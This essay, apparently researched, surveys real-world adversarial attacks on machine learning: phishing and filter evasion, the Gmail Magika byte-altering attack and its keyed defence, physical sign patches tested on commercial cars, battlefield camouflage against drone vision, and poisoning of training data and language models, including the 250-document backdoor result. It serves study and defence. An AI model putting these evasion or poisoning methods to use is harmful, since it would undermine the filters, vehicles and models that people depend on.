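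Phishing pages, which imitate banks and other well-known companies to collect passwords, provide evidence from real criminals. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that security companies have begun to use models that check whether a page looks like a famous brand's. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from one company whose detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which were sent to human experts.

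Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The criminals had used simple tricks that security specialists have known about for decades, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient. The criminals may not have intended many of the detector's failures, since Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of them to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

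Criminals evading image moderation also preferred simple methods. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic images that criminals had altered to pass automatic filters and advertise illegal services. They examined over 4,000 of these images, according to Class Central's summary of their conference talk. Yuan and colleagues explain in their slides that, unlike most researchers, these advertisers distorted their images visibly, and needed only to keep them attractive and the promotional message readable.

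This was operational use, and the number of images suggests that it worked repeatedly, although an image in circulation may have passed one filter and been blocked by another. The advertisers had little reason to use a more sophisticated method. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) found that ordinary changes to a picture could fool commercial image services, and people looking at an advertisement don't mind a little distortion.

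### The face-verification fraud

The Chinese invoice fraud, which targeted a tax authority in Shanghai, involved the largest known sum. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the criminals bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market. They used these to pass the face check on a government platform and then issued false tax invoices. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, the scheme began in 2018 and involved two people and a shell company.

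MITRE (2023) cites the case as an "adversarial attack" on face recognition with losses of over $77 million, but the term fits only loosely. The fraudsters presented a generated video of another person's face, as PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes, and the system matched it to that person. Although the recognition model was in a sense correct, the system failed to check that a live person was present. The fraudsters did not need the model's parameters.

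The amount is also uncertain. The South China Morning Post reported that the false invoices were valued at $76.2 million, whereas the ATLAS record lists $77 million as the amount the two people collected. An invoice's face value can be much higher than the profit from selling or using it.

### Counting queries and counting hours

The criminals in these cases chose methods that required few resources. Researchers usually measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. A criminal who wants to start a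 campaign quickly might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

Researchers have seldom counted such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although working systems often combine it with simpler models and hand-written rules. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses. None included the time people spent on the attack.

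The review ends in 2021 and covers only four conferences. Its finding concerns the questions researchers asked, and Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the individual results remain significant. An attack that takes a doctoral student six months can reveal a real weakness in a model without showing that a criminal would choose it over one that takes an hour.

### A gradient attack on Gmail

In at least one important system, a gradient attack might have been the easier choice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Gmail's defences against malicious attachments with the Gmail team's permission. Google cannot run its most thorough scanners on every file, so a small neural network called Magika helps to identify each attachment's type and send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another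 kind of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner. The attacker has to fool only Magika, which is much easier than fooling the scanner that specialises in PDFs.

Google had published Magika as open-source software, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version. Outsiders therefore had full knowledge of one component of an otherwise secret system. The researchers adapted a gradient method that others had developed for attacking language models. In a first test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them, but the researchers did not check whether the files would still open. In a second test, on seven common file types, they required the altered files to keep working, and changing 13 bytes achieved the same 90% rate.

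These percentages measure success against Magika alone. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another account of their own, and it arrived. They had picked a file that popular virus scanners did not already recognise. They also had to get around Gmail's other file-type checks, which they acknowledge could make some recipients less likely to open the file. They targeted no real users, so the attack reached step two.

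The researchers then worked with Google's engineers on a defence. Retraining the private model from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of transferred attacks to 35% with ten changed bytes, but attackers who trained several substitutes could recover much of the lost success. Training the model on altered files, the best-known defence against adversarial examples, lowered its accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered up to fifteen. Even a small fall in accuracy affects many users of a service that handles billions of emails a day.

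Google adopted a defence that lightly scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them, using one step of a standard encryption method. The model learns from files scrambled in the same way, so it can still recognise their types. An attacker without the key has to train substitute models on differently scrambled files, and attacks developed on those substitutes seldom work on the private model. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

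Google has deployed this defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks no longer work there. The model still has the same basic weakness, but outsiders no longer have the access they needed to exploit it easily. Someone who obtained the private model, or who could make a very large number of queries, might still succeed. The researchers also admit that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, because malware does not need to look unaltered to a human.

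Google's public release of the model made the attack easier, but it also allowed researchers to find and fix the problem. Before the test, an attacker with the right skills could have downloaded the model and done the same work in private.

### Whether anyone would notice

The main objection to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is that such private work may exist. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. But when they asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for forensic methods to determine how someone made an altered file. Without such methods, an investigator who finds a malicious file that passed a filter may never learn whether its author used an algorithm, a lucky guess or experience.

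Their phishing study could also have missed the best attacks because it covered pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-made adversarial example might leave the detector confident and wrong, so no human expert would review it. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) observed this effect in models that detect network intrusions. The deepest networks they tested were the easiest to fool and lost very little confidence when they made mistakes. The 9,000 uncertain pages are therefore good evidence about common criminal methods, but weak evidence that nobody uses a rarer and more skilful one.

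The objection also has limits, because an attack that passes every filter still has to affect somebody, and that person may report it. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, collected ten months of phishing messages that had got past the security systems of five companies but had been recognised by their recipients. If criminals had been using gradient methods on a large scale, investigators would have had many chances to find unusual files. A few careful attackers with valuable targets could more easily remain unknown.

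In some fields the obstacles are high enough to make even hidden use unlikely. Companies do not let outsiders query the systems that monitor their internal networks, and an attacker can change network traffic only within narrow technical limits. For these reasons elShehaby and Matrawy consider gradient attacks impractical against such systems, as did the earlier *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Malware scanners are easier to access because customers can run their own copies, and anyone could download Magika.

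The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper. Attackers have seldom needed gradients, because simpler methods have kept working against the systems they targeted. That could change wherever a company blocks those methods but leaves its model open to inspection.

AI tools might also change the balance by lowering the cost of the laboratory methods. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, argued in a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce that the expense lies in building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than in computing an adversarial example. AI agents now do this kind of software engineering well, so the cost has probably fallen.

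There is little public evidence so far that criminals have taken advantage of this for digital evasion. In May 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy still relied on Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there was no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients in a real intrusion. They thought the most practical attack was to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. AI tools can also make those simple changes cheaper, so criminals have a reason to switch to sophisticated methods only if those become cheaper relative to simple changes, or if simple changes stop working.

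## Noise tolerance and physical patches

An attacker who alters a file to get past a spam filter usually controls every byte that the model will read, but one who sticks a pattern on a road sign has much less control. A printer reproduces the pattern imperfectly, and a camera then records it at varying distances and angles and in varying light. An alteration that depends on the exact value of each pixel may not work after these changes.

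For a physical patch, the natural measure of noise tolerance is the average success rate over the distances, angles, light and cameras that the patch meets in the field:

noise tolerance = Σ w(c) × s(c)

Here c is one combination of conditions, s(c) is the share of images taken under those conditions in which the attack works, and w(c) is how often those conditions occur, with the values of w(c) adding up to 1. Suppose a patch always works from five metres away, straight ahead and in sunshine, but never otherwise. If one view in twenty meets these conditions, the noise tolerance is 5%. A researcher who photographed the patch once, under those conditions, would report 100%.

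### Printed images and spectacles

In early research on adversarial examples for neural networks, the altered files went straight into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the alterations still worked when printed on paper. They printed altered and unaltered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, a standard image classifier whose parameters they knew. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, in normal indoor light, and used 102 images for each version of the attack.

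The crudest of the three methods survived printing best. At the strongest setting tested in print, the classifier mislabeled about 64% of the altered photographs, though it also mislabeled about 20% of the unaltered ones.

The subtlest method worked almost perfectly on digital files but had little effect on photographs of printed images. At one medium setting, the classifier identified none of the altered files correctly. Once the images were printed and photographed, it identified 70% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 77% of the unaltered ones. Printing and photographing undid 86% of the alterations that had worked on the files.

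Kurakin and colleagues also selected images that the classifier misread with high confidence in digital form. With the subtler methods, these images often did worse than randomly chosen ones once printed and photographed, probably because those methods reach high confidence through fine adjustments among pixels, which a camera does not preserve. In a separate digital test, changing brightness or contrast undid few of the alterations, while blurring, random noise and image compression could undo 80% to 90% of the subtler ones. An attack's success on digital files is therefore a poor guide to its success in front of a camera, and ranking attacks by their digital results may even put them in the wrong order.

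The conditions also favored the attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that the printed images seemed to work only when they were directly in front of the camera and the light, distance and angle varied little.

Also in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames that made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer as somebody else. The frames cover only a small part of the image, but the patterns could change that part a great deal, and Sharif's group designed them with printing and photography in mind. But they took only one photograph for each image, from a short distance, according to *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). Those conditions are very different from a busy street, but closer to a face check at a door, where people stand still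 and look into the camera. An object's noise tolerance can therefore depend on where it is used.

### The dispute over moving cars

Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in July 2017 that autonomous cars were safe from the attacks then known, because a car approaching a sign sees it from a different distance in every frame. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with each of three methods, printed them on office paper and photographed them from two distances. They then counted how many signs were found by YOLO, a detector, which is a model that locates objects in a scene as well as naming them.

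| Version of the sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in a single step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by the search method from 2013 | 34% | 33% |

Two of the methods roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres and had no visible effect at 1.5 metres. But the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. In a smaller test with 30 signs, however, a coarser pattern that Lu and colleagues had computed for a different model worked better from further away. YOLO found 7% of those signs at 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at one distance and loses its effect at others.

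They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it took a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. A car that took a majority vote among its recent frames would have made the right decision.

Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their method of attacking a detector was not ideal and may have produced weak examples. They left open whether anyone could make an object that misled a model from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

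*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described a physical attack on road sign classifiers. Eykholt's group searched for a single alteration that would fool a classifier across many photographs of the same sign under different conditions, whereas earlier researchers had fitted an alteration to one image. The group applied the alteration to a real stop sign as a set of black and white stickers, and people could still read the sign without difficulty.

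The group photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every case. They then drove towards it at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car and checked every tenth frame. The classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of those frames. A different design that looked like graffiti worked from only ten of the 15 positions. Against a second classifier, the stickers worked from 12 positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

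The perfect score includes some narrow results. From five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. The experiment also favored the attackers. They had built both classifiers themselves and knew all the parameters. They cropped each image to the sign by hand, which a car would have to do automatically. When they cropped less precisely, the classifier still misread the sign in 90% of cases, but read it as the intended speed limit in only 70%.

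Both groups assumed that a car would take a majority vote among its frames. Under that rule, the attack would have failed in the drive by Lu and colleagues and succeeded in the drive by Eykholt and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the groups tested different alterations on different kinds of model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks* dealt only with classifiers, which receive a picture of a sign and only have to name it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's group later showed that leading detectors still recognised the stop signs that had fooled the classifiers.

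In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) contradicted the claim that detectors were safe. They reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled YOLO and a second standard detector, including with physical objects. All three had co-written the reassuring paper in July. Their attacks needed large changes to the image, and they called the existence of such examples surprising. The result answered the question they had left open in July, but only for research models that anyone could download.

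### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on the closed sign-reading system of a commercial car. The researchers had no access to the system's model, yet their altered speed limit signs consistently misled the car in real driving conditions. Two later groups, in 2022 and 2024, also tried their attacks on a commercial car, but each used only one vehicle model, so their tests don't show how many other cars would make the same mistake.

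In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States. They chose three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, that hide a sign from a model and had already worked on models they were not designed for. Since the manufacturers do not publish their software, the researchers computed each attack on two public models and hoped it would also work on the cars.

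On sunny afternoons, they drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. Counting only the signs that each car could read, there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, and they tested each one three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved the same car and the stop sign, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had measured transfer between research models. Those earlier figures did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, while Eykholt's method, published at 18.9%, reliably hid the stop sign from one of them.

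Nobody had released the code for the attacks, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original tests. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, while they tested one model each from four. They tested only in bright sunshine and at walking pace, so the results are little evidence of how the attacks would work in rain, in darkness or at normal speeds.

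Some of the 28 failures may have come from poor transfer rather than poor noise tolerance. The attackers had no copy of the target model, so some patterns may not have worked on it even in a perfect photograph. The attack on the car that missed the stop sign overcame both obstacles, and Wang's group informed the car's manufacturer.

### The 20-frame calculation

Wang and colleagues looked into why the attacks did so much worse on the road and found that most of the cars kept signs in memory after they were out of view. They parked each car, displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. In three of the four cars, the system kept the sign in memory until the car had passed the sign's location. An ordinary tracking program would have dropped it after about three seconds.

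A patch that hides a sign from such a system has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. One correct reading is enough to defeat it. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 90% of frames, and the car takes 20 frames on its approach. If the frames are independent, the chance that the patch works in all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. If the car took a majority vote among the same 20 frames, the patch would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. The success rate per frame is the same in both cases, so it says little about the danger unless one also knows how the car combines its frames.

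Real frames are not independent. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 25 mph moves about 56 centimetres between frames. Consecutive images show nearly the same view in the same light, so a patch that fails in one will probably fail in the next. If a patch works in 90% of frames, the share of approaches on which it hides the sign throughout can therefore be anything from 0% to 90%, rather than 12%. It is 0% if the patch always fails in the last two frames because the car is too close, and 90% if the patch works perfectly on nine days out of ten and fails completely on the tenth because of the weather.

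Wang and colleagues found that success depends strongly on distance. They printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors on the research models they had designed them for, so the attacker had full knowledge of the models and the attacks did not have to transfer to others.

| Distance to the stop sign | Eykholt's method | Attack from 2019 | Attack from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
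| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average over all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for a system with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The last row comes from multiplying the success rates along the approach, where earlier researchers had averaged them. For an approach with m chances to detect the sign, the estimate is

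P(hidden throughout) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

where each f is the success rate at that point of the approach. Wang's group calculated this for speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and for a range of assumptions about how quickly the system memorises a sign, then took the average. The product still treats the stages of the approach as independent, but it takes into account that one bad stretch of road can ruin the attack.

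Memory for signs cannot fully explain the results on commercial cars. The one car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the only car that an attack fooled had one. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor. Differences between the manufacturers' AI models and the public ones probably explain much of the rest.

Memory can also work against the defender, because if the system mistakes another object for a sign even briefly, the error stays in memory. Wang and colleagues compared two attacks from the same 2019 paper on research models unknown to the attacker. With memory included, they estimated a 12.4% success rate for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making the model detect a false one. They did not try false signs on the four commercial cars, so the low success rate in the car park applies only to hiding. An attack that needs to succeed only once, as planted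 instructions often do, depends much less on noise tolerance than one that must work continuously.

All of these road tests were proofs of concept, and they measured failures less serious than an accident. In the car park, an attack succeeded if a symbol was missing from a display, though a driver watching the road could still read the sign. The consequences would be greater in a car that acts on signs by itself, but even then a vandal could do more harm with less effort by taking the sign down, because that would affect every driver as well as every model.

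### Tyres and stripes in the war in Ukraine

Armies have a stronger motive than vandals to fool machines, and they have begun to disguise equipment from them. In the autumn of 2023, Russian forces laid car tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse cruise missiles that recognise a target by comparing it with stored images. Some observers thought instead that the tyres were makeshift armour.

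Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation a year later, saying in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as confirmation. But Moore was explaining why the military needs to retrain its models quickly, and the quoted remarks include no test result or case of a missile that missed. Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, was more careful, calling the defeat of AI the "presumed point" of the tyres in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*.

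Moore's remark is evidence that tyres can confuse some vision models. It is weaker evidence about what the Russian crews intended, and weaker still about whether any aircraft survived because of the tyres. It is also unclear whether the weapons involved used machine learning, since a missile can compare the scene below with a stored picture without it. If the tyres were meant for such missiles, they belong to the older history of decoys and camouflage.

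Around the beginning of June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint, including on the wheels. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) compares the markings with the "dazzle" patterns that the Royal Navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course. Ukrainian drones increasingly use machine vision to find targets, including trucks far behind the front. The paint appears intended to stop a drone from recognising a truck while the drone is searching on its own.

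Specialists thought this could work, but not for long. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images the model learned from. He expected any one pattern to stop working once developers retrained the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports the same view from AI experts. Newdick adds that a drone could even learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

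How long a pattern keeps working depends on how fast the other side can retrain its models. Moore worried about a process that takes six months when the enemy can change the appearance of an aircraft in a day. Central Command was looking for tools that would let its own analysts produce a new model in seven days or less.

Others doubted that the stripes worked even at first. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes a pro-war Russian channel that thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current drone algorithms and said that only use in practice would show whether they did. The channel's doubt carries some weight because it had no obvious reason to belittle its own side's camouflage. A Ukrainian officer told United24 Media that the paint would not stop his forces from burning the trucks, but he had reason to say so even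 if it was false.

The type of sensor may matter as much as the model. An infrared camera records heat, so stripes that stand out in daylight may barely show, especially at longer wavelengths. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from a British defence institute, says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. A photograph on social media shows only one of these conditions, but an estimate of the stripes' average effect in the field has to include them all.

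### Whether camouflage counts as a patch

Nobody has reported that a computer designed the stripes, and Newdick describes them as improvised. They therefore don't count as "adversarial" under the strictest definition, which requires a search for the most damaging change.

A physical patch is defined by its effect on the model, regardless of how it was designed. Spammers and advertisers have got past filters with simple tricks, so a definition that required optimisation would leave out most of what real attackers do.

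The broad definition could also include too much. Mud on a number plate makes a camera misread it, and so does fog. Fog is easy to exclude because nobody makes it to mislead a model. Traditional camouflage is harder to exclude, since it can confuse a drone's software even when its makers meant only to fool people. The striped trucks are a clearer case because the paint makes them more conspicuous to people, which suggests that whoever chose it expected the trucks to be viewed by a machine.

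Most accounts assume the stripes were aimed at Ukrainian vision models. If so, painting the trucks was operational use and reached step three of the scale, an attempt by a real attacker. It qualifies as a patch in the full sense only if a drone has misread a truck because of the stripes.

Even proof that the stripes worked would be little evidence that the patterns researchers compute also work. Unfamiliar paint exploits a gap in the training data, which Humphreys expects developers to close by adding the missing pictures. Computed patterns exploit a weakness in what the model has learned, and training on altered examples may only partly remove it. Likewise, the failure of computed stickers on four commercial cars is no evidence that tyres or stripes fail against drones.

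### What would show that it worked

A photograph of an undamaged striped truck doesn't show that the paint worked, because most trucks are not hit on most days. A photograph of a burnt one is also weak evidence that the paint failed to fool the software. Newdick points out that a human operator still takes part in the critical decisions with many AI-assisted drones. The operator may have spotted a truck that the paint hid from the software.

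Direct evidence would come from drone recordings. A good start would be one that showed the software failing to recognise a striped truck but recognising a plain one nearby, in the same light and at the same distance. With many such pairs, researchers could measure noise tolerance. Engineers could also test a captured or identical system on pictures of both kinds of truck, although this would be only a proof of concept.

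Finding out whether the paint saves trucks would require comparing losses among painted and plain trucks with similar routes, cargoes and exposure to drones. The comparison would be skewed if the army painted the trucks it considered most at risk. If drones destroyed 10% of plain trucks in a month and 5% of painted ones, reliably distinguishing that difference from chance would take about 430 trucks of each kind. Only the Russian army knows how many striped trucks it has lost, and only the Ukrainian side knows what its drones recognised. Each has a reason to keep its figures secret, since they could help Russia decide whether to repaint its trucks or Ukraine decide whether to retrain its drones.

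## Targeting and data poisoning

Someone who corrupts training data often doesn't know which model will learn from it, or whether any model will, whereas a soldier who paints stripes on a truck knows whose drones will film it. Researchers have shown that a small amount of corrupted data can be enough, and that getting it into a public collection can be cheap. But the clearest attempts by real attackers targeted systems that learned directly from their users, which let the attackers choose a specific system and soon see the results.

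### Three meanings of targeting

Suppose a fraudster wants one bank's loan model to approve any application that contains a certain phrase. The fraudster has to get data into that bank's training set, and the data has to teach the model to approve those applications rather than just make it less accurate. The model should still treat other applications normally, so that nobody notices before the fraudster applies.

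Targeting can mean choosing the victim, the effect or when the effect appears. An attack may allow one of these choices without the others. In the 2012 experiment on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues chose the victim, but the effect was only a general rise in errors. A backdoor lets the attacker choose when the effect appears, provided they can later get the chosen signal into the finished model's input. An attacker who publishes text on the open web can write it for a precise effect but has little control over who trains on it.

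### Why a poisoner usually acts blind

Before a web page can corrupt a language model, a developer's software has to collect it, and it has to pass the filters that remove junk and duplicates. During pretraining, the long first phase of training on a huge body of text, the model then has to learn what the attacker intended. Finally, the model has to retain what it learned through post-training, the later phase that turns it into a helpful assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

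If the released model behaves as usual, an outside attacker normally can't tell whether the developer never collected the poisoned page, a filter removed it, or post-training undid its effect, so they don't know what to change. Having to wait for a new model before each attempt also makes it harder to learn from failure. If an attack works once in twenty attempts on average, an attacker who can try it every hour can expect a success within a day, while one who has to wait six months for each new model can expect to wait ten years.

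Developers can also add defences without the attacker knowing. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual language model removed Russian propaganda sites, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They published this afterwards, but if they had not, the network's operators would have had no easy way to find out.

Attackers with inside access know more about their target. Developers often buy the examples for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a specific task, from outside contractors, and an attacker could infiltrate one of those contractors. Researchers have done less work on the practicality of this route than on that of poisoning data on the public web.

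### Tay and Gmail

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual style of young people. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist messages. Microsoft suspended the experiment and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

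The attackers got what they wanted, which puts the case at step four of the scale. It is less certain than most retellings suggest that they did so by poisoning Tay. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not disclose the flaw. Some of the offensive tweets appeared because users asked Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay composed others itself, and some of these may reflect what it learned from its attackers, but outsiders can't tell how many.

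Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping to shift the boundary that the filter had learned. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The evidence is clearer about the spammers' method than about its results.

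Bursztein does not say whether any of these attempts let more spam through, so there is evidence of repeated attempts but no known success. In the same post, Bursztein also counts as poisoning a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings. The campaign was an abuse of feedback, but an app's ranking can fall without a model being trained on the ratings.

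Attackers probably turned first to systems that learn from their users because they knew which system they were attacking and could see whether the attack was working. A Twitter user could write directly to Tay and see the effect at once in its replies. A spammer knows which filter they are attacking and can see whether mail starts to get through, though not why. Both systems accepted training data from anyone with an account. Spammers' business also depended on getting past the filter, so they had reason to keep trying.

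Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, comparing each new version of a filter with the old one before release, and requiring it to pass a test on a fixed set of known good and bad messages. These checks should catch a filter that has become worse overall, but may miss one with a backdoor.

Most language models now keep their parameters fixed while people use them, so a group of users can't retrain one in a few hours by sending it messages. But some assistants store notes between conversations, and an attacker may be able to corrupt those notes without retraining the model.

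### What $60 could buy

Outsiders who want to corrupt a large model usually have to go through the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether these outsiders could get their data into a training set, a question hundreds of earlier papers had not addressed.

Many image collections are lists of web addresses and captions. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the pictures again, and may receive something different from what the list's makers saw. Carlini's group found that some of the addresses were on expired domains. For $60, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. On Wikipedia, volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but anyone who trains on a copy made in the meantime still gets the vandalized text.

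Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of the data in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. They tried to make the model misclassify one particular image and succeeded in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to get a harmless image flagged as indecent and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Attackers could therefore choose the effect quite precisely, as well as the dataset, but not who would train on it. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded requests for images without serving any. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Such records show that somebody is collecting the data, but not whether it is for a commercial product or a student thesis.

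The group also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one older collection, they found a single domain that had changed hands and was serving different pictures, and its new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but the search was harder there. Over four million domains hosted at least one picture that had changed, mostly for innocent reasons, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed.

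### A fixed number of documents

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the strength of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. One earlier experiment on language models had poisoned 0.1%. This measure made large models look safe, because even a small share of their training data is an enormous amount of text to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

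The difference between a fixed share and a fixed number is a matter of simple arithmetic. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If an attack needs a share s of a training set of T tokens, and each corrupted document has L tokens on average, the attacker needs

n = s × T / L

documents, so n grows in step with the training set. In these experiments L was 1,680, and 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the smallest model. The table compares what an attacker would need if that share had to stay the same with what they would need if 250 documents were always enough.

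| Training set | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.0035% | Documents needed at a fixed number | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (not tested) | about 208,000 | 250, if the pattern holds | 0.000004% |

The first two rows correspond to real experiments, and the fixed number fits them. The last row is an extrapolation to a much larger training set. The result attracted attention because, if the pattern continues, collecting more text won't protect a developer and will give an attacker more places to plant documents.

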